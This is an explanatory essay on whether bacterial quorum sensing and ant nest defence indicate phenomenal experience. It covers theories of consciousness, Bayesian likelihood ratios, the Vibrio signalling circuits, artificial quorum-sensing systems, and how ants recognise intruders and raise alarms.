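# Does quorum sensing in bacteria or nest defence in ants indicate phenomenal experience?

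## What does it mean to ask whether a bacterium or an ant has experiences?

In quorum sensing, bacteria change their behaviour when enough of them are present. Each cell releases and can detect a signal molecule called an autoinducer. The molecule builds up as the population grows, and when its concentration passes a threshold, the cells switch on some activity together. Certain marine bacteria, for example, begin to glow.

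Ants also rely on chemical signals to defend a nest. A disturbed ant releases an alarm pheromone that makes nestmates flee, gather or attack, and hundreds of workers can soon swarm an intruder. Biologists also use the term "quorum sensing" when ants act only once enough nestmates are present.

We can easily describe quorum sensing and nest defence in mental terms, saying that bacteria take a census and reach a decision, or that ants are furious and want to protect their home. The question is whether any of these descriptions is literally true, and in particular whether a coordinated response is a reason to attribute experience to whatever produces it.

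### The terms

The usual definition of phenomenal experience, also called phenomenal consciousness, comes from Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which proposed that a creature is conscious exactly when there is "something that it is like to be that organism". Nagel explained in a note that he meant how things are for the creature itself, not what they resemble in human experience. For example, there is something it is like for a person to stub a toe, but presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. Qualia are the felt qualities of particular experiences, such as the way pain feels or red looks.

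"Sentience" is a more confusing term because people use it in two ways. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, distinguish a broad sense, the capacity for any subjective experience, from a narrow one, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The broad sense is the relevant one for asking whether an ant has any experiences. Experiences that feel good or bad are called valenced. Pain, for example, combines a sensation of injury somewhere in the body with an unpleasant feeling, and the unpleasant feeling makes it valenced. A creature could in principle be sentient only in the broad sense if, for example, it experienced colours but nothing felt good or bad to it.

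*Cell consciousness* (Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues, 2024) follows the psychologist Sara Shettleworth in defining cognition as receiving, processing, storing and acting on information from the environment. Cognition in this sense does not require feeling. A lift that stores which buttons people have pressed and stops at those floors meets a fair part of the definition. Nociception likewise means detecting and responding to damaging stimuli, whether or not the organism feels pain. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveyed the evidence on invertebrates, notes that even the roundworm *C. elegans* has the specialised sensory cells for it.

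Some writers deliberately blur these distinctions. Robinson and colleagues criticise defenders of the theory that all living cells are sentient for treating "sentience", "consciousness", "cognition" and "intelligence" as near-synonyms. If the words are used that way, any bacterium that processes information has feelings by definition, and whether it does is no longer an empirical question.

Cognition and experience are different concepts, but cognition can still be evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* uses the example of fever and influenza. Either can occur without the other, yet a fever is still a sign of flu. Whether clever behaviour is likewise a sign of experience depends on how often one occurs without the other.

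### Responding without reported experience

Humans quite often react to something without, or before, consciously feeling it. A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before the burn begins to hurt. Waldhorn (2019), in *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?*, examined 53 features that might indicate valenced experience in animals to see which can occur unconsciously in people. Reactions to noxious stimuli and some simple forms of learning were the most likely to do so. Waldhorn concluded that such a feature, taken by itself, may be no evidence of consciousness at all.

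Perception can also be unconscious. In backward masking, experimenters flash one image and immediately follow it with another. People report seeing only the second, although the first can still influence what they do next. The technique lets researchers separate conscious from unconscious vision, and one group has recently adapted it for macaques. Browning and Birch point out that no equivalent exists for emotion, even though there is evidence that some human emotional states are unconscious too. This is a problem for studying nest defence, because an emotion is the obvious thing to suspect in a charging ant.

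The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that much of what people call a fear response, in humans and other mammals, comes from a "defensive survival circuit" separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience. If he is right, even an animal that can feel fear can have a well-aimed defensive reaction without feeling it.

These cases prove a little less than people sometimes conclude, because they show only that the person reports no experience. If some part of the nervous system felt something but had no route to speech, the person would still sincerely deny feeling anything. T. H. Huxley faced a version of this problem in 1874. He described frogs that kept making much the same reflex movements after losing large parts of the brain. He argued that a frog without a brain could not be conscious, so consciousness must be superfluous to the behaviour. But someone who believes bacteria are sentient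 would reject his premise that experience needs a brain. The human cases still shift the burden of proof onto those who claim that bacteria or ants have experiences, because processing information and responding usefully to it are not enough to show experience.

### Starting from the human case

Nobody observes another creature's experience directly. People know their own pains without inference, but they know other people's only through behaviour. Better instruments would not obviously help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes the philosopher A. J. Ayer's remark that even telepathy "is no better than the telephone". A telepath who shared an ant's alarm would be feeling their own alarm, not observing the ant's.

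In practice, we hardly doubt that other people have experiences, because they talk at length and what they say fits what they do. The doubt is serious for insects. Nagel wrote about bats instead of wasps or flounders because people "gradually shed their faith" in experience as they move down the tree of life.

Whether a creature has experiences is a different question from what those experiences are like. Nagel's argument is about the second question. A person who imagines having webbed arms and eating moths learns only what it would be like for a *human* to behave as a bat does. So our inability to imagine being an ant is no evidence that ants have no experiences.

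The older method of judging whether another creature has experiences is analogy. John Stuart Mill argued that other people probably have feelings because they have bodies like his and behave in ways that, in his own case, came from feelings. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan described a second step, from other people to animals. The standard objection is that this reasoning generalises from a single case, but another objection is stronger for ants and bacteria. The philosopher Alec Hyslop warned that like effects need not have like causes, so similar behaviour may have a quite different source. The safe principle is that like causes have like effects, so Mill's first similarity, the body, matters more. An ant has a brain and nerves, but a bacterium has neither, so the analogy for bacteria rests on behaviour alone.

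The other method is inference to the best explanation. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what they observe, and Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that people believe in other minds for the same reason. The attraction is that the creature need not resemble a human very closely. Rethink Priorities sets this out as a procedure for animals:

1. Find the combination of features that states like pain typically produce in humans.
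2. See which animals have that combination, allowing for the different ways in which different bodies might express it.
3. Look for defeaters, meaning facts that would undercut the explanation. (The example given is opening people's heads and finding crude receivers taking signals from a robotics factory.)

The difficulty starts at the third step. A paramecium, a single-celled organism covered in tiny hairs, backs away from strong salt solution or acid and may discharge defensive filaments. Browning and Birch presume that even people who believe fish feel pain would find it implausible that a single cell does, because it lacks a central nervous system. Yet fish lack a neocortex, the part of the brain that scientists most closely associate with conscious experience in humans, and the same people do not accept that this defeats the evidence for fish pain. Browning and Birch think that, without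 highly controversial assumptions, current theory cannot explain why one absence should count and not the other.

The method also depends on human experience, because someone has to know what pain does in people before looking for its effects in ants. Robinson and colleagues, who are sceptical of bacterial sentience, concede that a human-centred approach could bias researchers against species unlike us. But they see no alternative to using humans as the reference point, because only in humans is the experience not in doubt.

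### How much a behaviour should count

Both methods leave it vague how far a given behaviour ought to move anyone. Probability theory can tighten this up. A behaviour is evidence of experience only so far as it is likelier with experience than without it. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the behaviour if the organism has experience ÷ probability of the behaviour if it does not*

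Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that the organism has experience before anyone considers the behaviour, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that ants have experiences, the odds are 1 to 9. A behaviour with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 10%, however impressive the behaviour looks. A ratio of 4 changes the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. A ratio below 1 is evidence against experience, so a ratio of one quarter lowers the probability from 10% to just under 3%.

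People tend to forget the second probability in the ratio, which is how likely the behaviour would be in a creature without feelings. Natural selection favours creatures that retreat from damaging chemicals, whether or not they feel anything. If, to use invented numbers, 95% of feeling creatures and 90% of unfeeling ones would retreat, the ratio is about 1.06, and seeing a creature retreat raises the 10% probability that it has feelings to only 10.5%.

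The number of animals observed can also mislead. Two independent signs of experience, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would together have a ratio of 16 and raise a probability of 10% to 64%. But when a hundred ants respond to the same pheromone through the same mechanism, their responses are not independent. Once we know how one ant responds, the other ninety-nine add almost nothing to the case that an ant feels.

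The formula does not supply the prior. Someone who gives bacteria a one in a thousand chance of having experiences, then observes a behaviour with a likelihood ratio of 4, should end up at about 0.4%. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems, humans and chickens, and call the choice of prior contentious and subjective. They gave every system the same prior, one in six, partly because it made the differences between the results easy to see. They trusted the direction and size of the change more than the final probabilities, which seems right for ants as well.

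The Thing of Things blog post *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* gives the model's overall ratios as about 28 for humans and 4.6 for chickens. Because those figures summarize a large body of evidence on each species, a ratio of 4 from one behaviour would be large.

The ratios come mostly from humans, and Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) caution in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that a ratio that holds for humans may not hold for systems with very different bodies and organisation. If a sign cannot apply to a creature at all, they set its ratio to 1, so an ant's failure to report feelings is no evidence that it has none.

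The ratio also depends on one's theory of experience, which is probably the biggest obstacle to agreement. Shiller and colleagues ran their model under 13 different views of what indicates consciousness. On one view the sign is that a creature represents things as good or bad for it, and on another it is that a creature represents its own mental states. If an ant's attack depends on something in the ant registering the intruder as bad, the attack has a ratio well above 1 on the first view and not much above 1 on the second. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, doubt that any behaviour is relevant. Quorum sensing has no special weight even on the theory that all living cells are sentient, since a cell that never did it would be just as sentient.

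Chandaria and colleagues illustrate the effect with a fly. They made up the inputs, so the results are not an estimate for real flies. When they put most weight on theories about behaviour and computation, the probability of consciousness was 0.84. When they moved the weight to theories about the living body and its surroundings, it rose to 0.98 with the same evidence.

### Cell, ant or group

So far, "the organism" has meant whatever might have experiences. Here that could be a single bacterial cell, a single ant, or a whole bacterial population or ant colony. Each needs its own prior and likelihood ratio, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about another.

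Whether a group has experiences is a separate question from whether its members do. Every person in a panicking crowd may be terrified, but it does not follow that the crowd itself is terrified too. The inference also fails from a whole to its parts. A person feels pain, but few would conclude that each of the person's nerve cells does.

Robinson and colleagues repeat an objection to cell sentience that seems to me to slip at exactly this point.

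If a person does not feel a reflex, that does not tell us whether any of the cells involved felt something. So the fact that the nervous system does a great deal unconsciously does not rule out every nerve cell being conscious, as one objection claims it does. There are better reasons to doubt that cells are sentient.

Ordinary descriptions of quorum sensing and nest defence often switch between the individual and the group. Each bacterium responds only to the concentration of a molecule around it, so if anything keeps track of the number of cells, it is the population, though "the bacteria know how many they are" sounds like a remark about individual bacteria. "The colony is angry" attributes to the group a state that, if it exists at all, might belong only to the ants. The coordination that makes both behaviours striking is a property of the group, so it bears most directly on whether the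 group has experiences. Whether a single cell or ant has them depends on what happens inside it.

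## How does quorum sensing work, and can lifeless systems do it?

Biologists discovered quorum sensing in *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that lives in seawater and in the light organs of some squid and fish. Its best-studied host is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which is active at night and shines the bacteria's light downwards to hide its shadow. A young squid can pick up the bacteria from water with only about 1,000 of them per millilitre. Inside the light organ, they glow and can multiply to more than 10 billion per millilitre.

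### How *Vibrio fischeri* switches on its light

Verma and Miyashiro (2013), in *Quorum Sensing in the Squid-Vibrio Symbiosis*, give the standard account of the mechanism:

1. Each cell makes a little of an enzyme, LuxI, which produces the autoinducer. (Its chemical name is 3-oxo-C6-HSL.)
2. The autoinducer diffuses out through the cell membrane, and it can diffuse into other cells the same way. Where cells are sparse, most of it drifts off.
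3. As the cells multiply, the autoinducer builds up. At around 100 to 200 nanomolar (nM, billionths of a mole per litre) it binds to a protein inside the cell, LuxR, and activates it.
4. The activated LuxR proteins attach in pairs to the DNA just ahead of a row of light genes. There they recruit the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, the first stage in making the proteins.
5. The cell makes luciferase, an enzyme whose reaction gives off light, along with other enzymes that supply luciferase with its ingredients.
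6. The gene for LuxI sits in the same row, so the cell also makes more LuxI, which makes more autoinducer. This is positive feedback, and it turns a gradual build-up into a switch.

The bacteria do not count cells at any step in this sequence. Bonnie Bassler, who worked out much of how quorum sensing works, told the physicist Sean Carroll in a 2026 interview that bacteria "really have no clue how many other cells are around". Individual cells in the same culture also differ a good deal in brightness, even though the flask as a whole appears to glow evenly.

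The textbook circuit is incomplete. *V. fischeri* has a second autoinducer, C8-HSL, made by the enzyme AinS, and biologists had thought it mainly primed the LuxI system at lower densities. Bellissimo, Septer and colleagues (2024), in *Deletion of luxI increases luminescence of Vibrio fischeri*, removed the whole *luxI* gene and expected a dim strain, but got one that was brighter than the original and still lit up only as the culture grew dense. When they also removed the gene for AinS, the bacteria stayed dim, so C8-HSL can trigger the light by itself. The researchers propose that some stretch of the *luxI* gene or its RNA normally represses the light genes, and that deleting it lifted that repression.

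### A different circuit with the same result

*Vibrio harveyi*, another glowing marine bacterium, also lights up at high density, but it gets there almost backwards. It makes three autoinducers, and each has its own receptor in the cell's membrane. Two of the receptors are LuxN and LuxPQ. *Time-resolved proteomic analysis of quorum sensing in Vibrio harveyi* sets out what happens while the cells are sparse. With no autoinducer bound to them, the receptors act as kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. The phosphate passes to a protein named LuxU and then to another, LuxO. LuxO with phosphate attached switches on the genes for five small RNA molecules, and these block production of the master regulator that the light genes need. (Confusingly, biologists call this regulator LuxR too, although it is a different protein from the LuxR of *V. fischeri*.)

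As the autoinducers accumulate, they bind to the receptors and change the receptors' shape. In LuxPQ, binding rotates one half of a paired receptor relative to the other. The receptors stop acting as kinases and become phosphatases, which remove phosphate. LuxO then loses its phosphate, the small RNAs disappear, the master regulator builds up and the cell glows.

In *V. fischeri*, the signal activates the light genes, while in *V. harveyi* it lifts a block on them. Someone watching a flask of each go from dark to bright could not tell which flask used which mechanism. This is a reason for caution about inferring a cell's inner workings from collective behaviour, and for even more caution about inferring phenomenal experience.

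### A minimal model

One equation captures the main features of the switch. Hense, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Spatial Heterogeneity of Autoinducer Regulation Systems*, use the same kind of production term to model bacterial colonies, with further terms for diffusion and nutrients. For a well-stirred flask it reduces to:

**dA/dt = n[p₀ + p₁Aʰ/(Kʰ + Aʰ)] − kA**

- *A* is the concentration of autoinducer, and dA/dt is how fast it changes.
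- *n* is the number of cells per millilitre.
- *p₀* is the basal rate, the amount of autoinducer that each cell releases per second whatever its surroundings.
- *p₁* is the most that feedback can add to that rate.
- *K* is the concentration at which feedback reaches half its full strength.
- *h*, the Hill coefficient, sets how steeply feedback rises around *K*. A value of 2 is reasonable where the activating proteins work in pairs.
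- *k* is the fraction of the autoinducer lost per second, whether it breaks down or washes away.

The term in brackets is what one cell makes. Multiplying it by *n* gives what all the cells make, and subtracting *kA* accounts for what is lost.

Some purely illustrative numbers show how the threshold arises. Suppose *K* is 10 nM, which is about 6×10¹² molecules per millilitre, each cell releases 10 molecules per second, and *k* is 0.001 per second, so that a molecule lasts about 17 minutes on average. If we ignore feedback for the moment, the concentration settles where production equals loss, at *A* = *np₀/k*. It reaches *K* when

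*n* = *kK/p₀* = 0.001 × 6×10¹² ÷ 10 = 6×10⁸ cells per millilitre.

The threshold is therefore about 600 million cells per millilitre. It is proportional to the rate at which the signal disappears, so it would be 300 million at half that rate and 60 million at a tenth.

Feedback lowers the density at which the jump happens, because a cell's output starts to climb before the concentration reaches *K*. Suppose that *h* is 2 and that feedback can add up to 1,000 molecules per second, a hundred times the basal rate. Solving for the points where production and loss balance shows that a growing population now jumps to the "on" state at about 30 million cells per millilitre. If someone then dilutes the culture, it stays on until the density falls to about 12 million, because each cell now makes so much autoinducer that fewer cells can keep the culture on.

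This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. At 20 million cells per millilitre, the model has two stable states. A culture sits at about 0.4 nM if it reached this density from a lower one, and at about 30 nM if it reached it from a higher one. The tipping point between the two states is roughly 3 nM.

Only some circuits have this property. In a similar model, Fujimoto and Sawai (2013), *A Design Principle of Group-level Decision Making in Cell Populations*, found that two stable states are possible with a Hill coefficient of 2 but not with 1. In the equation above with *h* = 2, two stable states also require the maximum feedback to be more than eight times the basal rate. With weaker feedback, the concentration rises smoothly as cells are added and falls along the same path as they are removed.

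Hysteresis occurs in real bacteria. *Coordination of the Arc Regulatory System and Pheromone-Mediated Positive Feedback*, a study of *V. fischeri*, notes that two populations of equal density can have different amounts of signal if one of them was recently stimulated. This can fairly be called a simple memory, but only in the sense that a light switch stays where someone last pushed it, and one differential equation is enough to produce it.

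Fujimoto and Sawai also asked why some populations switch all at once and others gradually. The difference depends on where the feedback happens. If the autoinducer that a cell makes can build up inside that cell and activate it, cells turn on one by one, and active and inactive cells coexist, as in *V. harveyi*. If the feedback works mainly through the signal that all the cells share, the population switches together. So even the unanimity of some bacterial populations can be explained by the rates at which cells make and secrete a molecule, relative to the threshold for responding to it.

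### What does the signal measure?

The term "quorum sensing" implies that the function of the autoinducer is to measure population density. The usual rationale is that some activities benefit bacteria only when many cells do them at once. For instance, a few bacteria that release a little toxin into an animal accomplish nothing, but a large number releasing toxin together may overwhelm its defences. Biologists have disputed for over twenty years whether measuring density is the autoinducer's function.

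The dispute is hard to settle because, in the model, the concentration before feedback begins depends on *np₀/k*. A cell that responds to the concentration cannot separate out *n*, so doubling the number of cells has the same effect as halving the rate at which signal is lost.

In 2002 the microbiologist Rosemary Redfield proposed that *k* was the important part. On her "diffusion sensing" hypothesis, a cell releases a molecule that takes little energy to make, to test whether substances stay nearby or drift away before it secretes ones that take more energy, such as digestive enzymes. A single cell can then reach the threshold if its molecules stay nearby. With the illustrative numbers above, 600 million cells per millilitre is one cell per 1,700 cubic micrometres, so one bacterium shut in a cube about 12 micrometres wide would reach the threshold with no neighbours.

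The faster an autoinducer diffuses, the thicker a biofilm, the slimy layer in which many bacteria live, must be to trigger quorum sensing. In calculations from *Unveiling bacterial communication with a MATLAB GUI*, the film must be 0.45 mm thick when diffusion is slow and 1 mm thick when it is five times as fast. According to a later proposal called "efficiency sensing", cells cannot distinguish density from confinement but do not need to, because both affect whether secreting something is worthwhile, and the autoinducer reflects their combined effect.

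Moreno-Gámez, Hochberg and van Doorn (2023), in *Quorum sensing as a mechanism to harness the wisdom of the crowds*, focus on *p₀* instead. They start from two facts that fit poorly with the idea that quorum sensing just measures density. Many bacteria release more or less autoinducer depending on stresses such as antibiotics or starvation, which makes it a poor measure of density. Quorum sensing also often controls things that benefit a cell whether or not its neighbours join in, such as forming a tough spore. They suggest that each cell's output reflects its own unreliable reading of the environment, so the shared concentration works as an average of many readings, which tends to be more accurate than a single one.

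To test whether this advantage could be enough to make quorum sensing evolve, they simulated bacteria on a grid. The environment switched at random between two states, one in which cells did best with a certain gene on and one in which they did best with it off. Each cell began with a noisy estimate of the current state. A heritable number set how freely the signal crossed a cell's membrane. It started at zero, so at first no cell influenced any other. Over 2,500 generations, in 200 runs, signal exchange spread through the population, slowly at first and then quickly once enough neighbours were taking part. It spread only if the individual estimates were right more often than wrong. It did better when offspring stayed near their parents and when diffusion was neither very low nor very high. It did poorly in a patchwork environment, where neighbouring cells often faced different conditions.

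The simulation shows that pooling information could have driven the evolution of quorum sensing by itself, but not that it did, because Moreno-Gámez and colleagues deliberately left out every other benefit, including the benefit of acting together. They say their hypothesis is compatible with the density hypothesis, and different species may well use the same kind of circuit for different purposes. Nutrition also matters in a model by Hense and colleagues, where moderately starved cells release more autoinducer, so a hungry colony switches on at a smaller size than a well-fed one.

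The dispute matters here because mental descriptions of quorum sensing, in which bacteria notice they have company and act on it, nearly always assume the density theory. But a bacterium alone in a tight pore can receive the same concentration of autoinducer as one among hundreds of millions, and as far as this circuit goes, it will respond the same way. If the response came with a feeling of being in a crowd, the solitary bacterium would have that feeling too.

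### Quorum sensing without life

In the equation, *n* could be the number of any objects, living or not, that release a substance and respond to it. This suggests that lifeless things should also be capable of quorum sensing, and chemists have built several kinds that are.

*Communication and quorum sensing in non-living mimics of eukaryotic cells* (Niederholtmeyer, Chaggan and Devaraj, 2018) describes tiny capsules that the researchers made with porous plastic shells. Each held a lump of clay gel loaded with DNA, which stood in for a cell nucleus. The capsules cannot feed, grow or divide, and they still worked after two years in storage. The researchers started them by adding a solution containing ribosomes and the other machinery for making proteins from DNA.

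One gene in the capsules coded for an enzyme, T3 RNA polymerase, that leaked out through the pores. A second gene coded for a green fluorescent protein, and only that enzyme could switch it on. When a 4.5-microlitre droplet held few capsules, the enzyme became too dilute and nothing glowed. At about 400 capsules, the droplet switched sharply from off to on, without needing positive feedback. At that point, the concentration of DNA for the enzyme was 12.5 picomolar (trillionths of a mole per litre), close to the 10 picomolar at which the same genes reached half their full activity in plain solution without capsules. Capsules with a fluorescent gene that did not depend on the leaked enzyme glowed at any density, which confirmed that the enzyme signal caused the dependence on density.

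The capsules' abilities arguably come from biology, since ribosomes and genes come from living things. Other systems use much less biological material. *Quorum sensing communication between lipid-based artificial cells* describes giant bubbles of lipid, the material of cell membranes, filled with enzymes and other biological molecules that respond to them. The bubbles' collective output depended on their number, how close together they were and how much chemical fuel they had.

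*A Gene-Free Minimal System for Synthetic Quorum Sensing in Protocell Communities* (Cowing, 2026) describes a system of droplets without genes or membranes. The droplets form when a positively charged polymer and the small molecule ATP clump together in water. They contain trypsinogen, the inactive form of the digestive enzyme trypsin. Trypsin converts trypsinogen into more trypsin, so a small dose sets off a chain reaction. Trypsin also releases a fluorescent dye, and it diffuses between droplets much as autoinducer diffuses between cells. The signal stayed below the threshold when there were few droplets, but when there were many, the whole population lit up and amplification was up to four times as fast. Changing the ingredients shifted the threshold almost tenfold.

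Quorum sensing can also work without enzymes. Taylor, Tinsley and Showalter (2015), in *Insights into collective cell behaviour from populations of coupled chemical oscillators*, describe experiments with the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a mixture of simple chemicals alternates between two states for hours. They fixed the reaction's catalyst, an iron compound, onto plastic beads less than about a millimetre across, then stirred on the order of 100,000 beads at a time into a bath of acid, bromate and malonic acid. Each bead turns from red to blue and back as the reaction cycles. The beads also release bromous acid, which speeds up its own production and so acts as an autoinducer.

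The outcome depended on the stirring speed. With slow stirring, the plastic beads cycled even at low density, each at its own pace, and gradually fell into step as more were added. Fast stirring stripped bromous acid off the beads so quickly that below a critical density the reaction couldn't start and no bead changed colour. Adding beads past that density made nearly all of them suddenly start flashing together, even though their chemistry varied and they would have cycled at different paces alone.

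Unlike bacteria, the beads have no genes to regulate, and they pulse, whereas *V. fischeri* turns on and stays on. Taylor and colleagues do not claim that any organism works exactly like this, and they quote Alan Turing's description of his own model of a growing embryo as "an idealization, and consequently a falsification". They do identify a shared mechanism, in which a substance promotes its own production and passes between individuals through their surroundings. Fujimoto and Sawai similarly concluded from theory that the same quantity determines both whether bacteria switch gradually or all together and how rhythmic activity begins in yeast, slime moulds and chemical beads.

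### The cellular Turing test

A "cellular Turing test" makes a more direct comparison by checking whether bacteria respond to artificial cells as they would to each other. It is named after Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether a person conversing with it can tell it from a human. Lentini, Noël Yeh and colleagues (2017) reported such a test with *V. fischeri* in *Two-Way Chemical Communication between Artificial and Natural Cells*. They built artificial cells that detected a signal from the bacteria and responded by making and releasing the *V. fischeri* autoinducer, then added them to cultures with few bacteria. According to Chemistry World, the bacteria then glowed much as they do in response to each other.

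To score the artificial cells, the team also measured which genes were active in the bacteria, using normal communication among *V. fischeri* as the benchmark. According to Damiano and Stano (2020), in *On the “Life-Likeness” of Synthetic Cells*, the activity of 175 bacterial genes differed from the benchmark when the artificial cells could receive the signal but not reply. When they could reply, only 107 genes differed, so the replies corrected 68 of the 175 differences, or 39%.

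Damiano and Stano object that the 39% score depends entirely on the artificial cells' effect on the bacteria, so it cannot distinguish between very different things that have that effect. It therefore doesn't mean that the cells were 39% alive. The cells made two proteins of their own, the receptor and the enzyme that produces the reply. A simpler cell supplied with a ready-made receptor would also have scored 39%, and so would a far more complex one, which nobody can yet build, that made all of its hundred-odd components. They suggest that the real artificial cell might score below 1% if it were judged by how much of its own machinery it makes.

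In 2009 the chemist Ben Davis and colleagues had already built an even cruder system. They ran the formose reaction, which makes sugars from formaldehyde, inside lipid bubbles. Some of the products leaked out, combined with borate in the surrounding liquid and made *V. harveyi* respond as if to one of its own autoinducers. The bubbles had no genes or proteins for producing the signal, so the response of *V. harveyi* did not show that another living cell was nearby.

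### Is quorum sensing evidence of experience?

Very few people think that plastic beads have experiences. If they don't, coordinated switching at a threshold density can happen without experience. That alone does not settle the likelihood ratio for bacteria, because the ratio depends on how often *bacteria* without experience would have quorum sensing, which nobody can learn from beads.

There are good reasons to think that organisms without experience would often have quorum sensing. It requires few parts. Bassler guesses that autoinducers began as waste that leaked out of cells, and that quorum sensing began once some bacterium evolved a receptor for the waste. She says the genomes now available contain tens of thousands of examples. Natural selection can favour it for any of the functions researchers have proposed, and none of them requires a cell to feel anything. So the likelihood ratio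 is probably only a little above 1, as it was for retreating from damaging chemicals, and quorum sensing should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether bacteria have experience.

Knowing how the circuit works further weakens the evidence for experience. A person who sees a flask light up without knowing why might reasonably wonder whether something in it had made a decision. Once they know about LuxI, LuxR and the autoinducer, they can predict the light from the chemistry, whether or not the cells have experiences, so seeing it gives them no further evidence either way. When *V. fischeri* glowed brighter without *luxI*, contrary to the prediction, Bellissimo and colleagues looked for a missing piece of gene regulation, and they already had a candidate.

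A defender of bacterial experience can fairly reply with Hyslop's point that similar effects can have different causes. A person and a tape recorder can both produce the word "ouch", and the recorder is no evidence that the person feels nothing. Bacteria may do through experience what beads do through chemistry alone, or they may have other properties that make experience likely. They maintain themselves, repair damage, control what crosses their membranes and can die. Quorum sensing also helps a bacterium survive, whereas nothing is good or bad for a bead.

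The first half of this reply is weak, because the mechanism is largely known. The artificial cells of Lentini and colleagues released the same molecule as *V. fischeri*, and the bacterial circuit works by the ordinary binding of molecules to proteins and DNA. Experience might accompany that process in a living cell, but it isn't needed to explain why the bacteria produce light.

The second half may be right, but it is no longer an argument from quorum sensing. A bacterium repairs itself and controls its membrane even when it is alone in the open sea, and species without quorum sensing do so too. The mutant that Bellissimo and colleagues made by deleting the genes for both LuxI and AinS stays dim however crowded its culture becomes, but it still feeds, grows and divides, and it can still die. If those properties make experience likely, they make it as likely in the mutant as in its glowing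 relatives.

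## How do ants defend a nest?

Ants under attack coordinate partly as bacteria do, by responding to the concentration of a chemical around them. But an ant has a brain, so far more can happen between the signal and the response. Following a single intrusion, in which a worker from another colony walks into the nest, helps show how much of nest defence depends on the brain.

### Recognising a stranger

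Ants recognise one another by the smell of the waxy compounds that coat their bodies. They detect these compounds with their antennae. In the clonal raider ant (*Ooceraea biroi*), for example, an intruder from another colony has the same compounds as the nest's own ants but in different proportions, according to Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe*.

Ants can quickly distinguish the odour of their own colony from that of another. In *Rapid Decision-Making with Side-Specific Perceptual Discrimination in Ants*, ten restrained carpenter ant workers all opened their mandibles, the first sign of aggression, within 160 milliseconds of meeting another colony's odour. They did not respond to their own colony's odour. Mice take about 200 milliseconds to make a comparable two-way discrimination. Ants can also recognise a foreign odour without touching its source. In *Friends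 and Foes from an Ant Brain's Point of View*, researchers held warmed dummies near tethered workers, who threatened dummies with a foreign odour more often than those with their own colony's odour. Only 1 worker in 20 threatened a dummy with its own colony's odour.

To classify an odour as foreign, an ant must compare it with a stored standard, which biologists call a template. According to *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems*, newly emerged workers have almost no odour of their own, which has allowed researchers to move them into other nests and even raise different species together. Within a few days the workers take on the colony's odour, and such moves no longer work. They seem to form their template over the same period.

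Adult ants keep updating which smells they tolerate. Tiphaine Bailly and colleagues at Rockefeller placed young raider ants in colonies of a genetically different line. After a month, the newcomers smelled like their hosts and did not attack them. If the researchers then cut off contact, aggression returned within about a week, but brief, occasional meetings prevented this. Tolerance also survived five days of complete separation, which suggests memory, because a sense organ that has merely got used to a smell typically recovers within minutes or hours. The learning had a limit, though, since even ants that had lived apart from their kin since the egg stage accepted ants of their own genotype.

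So recognising a stranger takes detection and memory, but it doesn't obviously take feeling. A bank's fraud software doesn't need feelings to compare each payment with a customer's past spending and adjust as the customer's habits change.

### Raising the alarm

A worker that detects the intruder may bite it or spray it with formic acid. The worker may also release alarm pheromone, which ants make and store in glands in the head or near the sting.

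Nestmates that smell the pheromone usually start moving faster. *Sparse and stereotyped encoding implicates a core glomerulus for ant alarm behavior* (Hart, Frank and colleagues, 2023) divides the responses that follow into aggression and panic. Panicking ants run away from the source or in no clear direction, and may evacuate the nest, carrying their young. The reaction depends on the species, the chemicals and their concentration, and the circumstances. Clonal raider ants panic, although *The alarm pheromone and alarm response of the clonal raider ant* (Lopes, Frank and colleagues) reports that they sometimes approach the source first.

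The alarm can also spread by relay, if ants that smell the pheromone release more of it. Hart and colleagues suspect that this happened when raider ants occasionally panicked at a compound that does not normally cause panic. Such a relay is positive feedback, as when *V. fischeri* responds to its autoinducer by making more of it.

Alarm pheromones are volatile, so they disperse once the ants stop releasing them. As the concentration drops, fewer workers encounter enough pheromone to stay agitated. The alarm can therefore fade without any ant judging that the danger is over.

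### A proportionate response without a commander

If its workers differ in how much provocation they need before they respond, a colony can send a few to a small disturbance and hundreds to a large one, even though no ant decides how many should go.

Rossi, d'Ettorre and Giurfa (2018), in *Pheromones modulate responsiveness to a noxious stimulus in honey bees*, describe a model of when a honeybee joins in defending its nest. Each bee has a "defensive score" that depends on traits such as its age and genes, and on conditions such as the weather and the food available. The bee joins the defence if its score exceeds an internal threshold. In their extension of the model, alarm pheromone raises the score and pheromones associated with food lower it. The bee weighs its needs in a minimal sense, since several considerations affect one outcome, but simple addition would be enough to do this.

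Suppose a colony has 100 workers, in which one responds to 1 unit of pheromone, another needs 2 units, and so on up to 100. Releasing 10 units would then mobilise 10 workers, and releasing 40 would mobilise 40. If every worker instead had a threshold of 50 units, 49 units would mobilise none of them and 50 would mobilise all of them.

Now suppose that each mobilised worker adds *a* units of its own. If the original disturbance supplies *s* units, the number of mobilised workers, *N*, settles where

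**N = s + aN, so N = s/(1 − a)**

With *a* at 0.5, a disturbance of 10 units mobilises 20 workers, and with *a* at 0.8 it mobilises 50. When the intruder leaves and *s* falls to zero, *N* falls to zero too. This holds only if *a* is below 1. If *a* were above 1, the smallest disturbance would mobilise every worker, and the alarm would sustain itself until the glands were empty. This would be an extreme case of the hysteresis that keeps a bacterial culture glowing after it is diluted.

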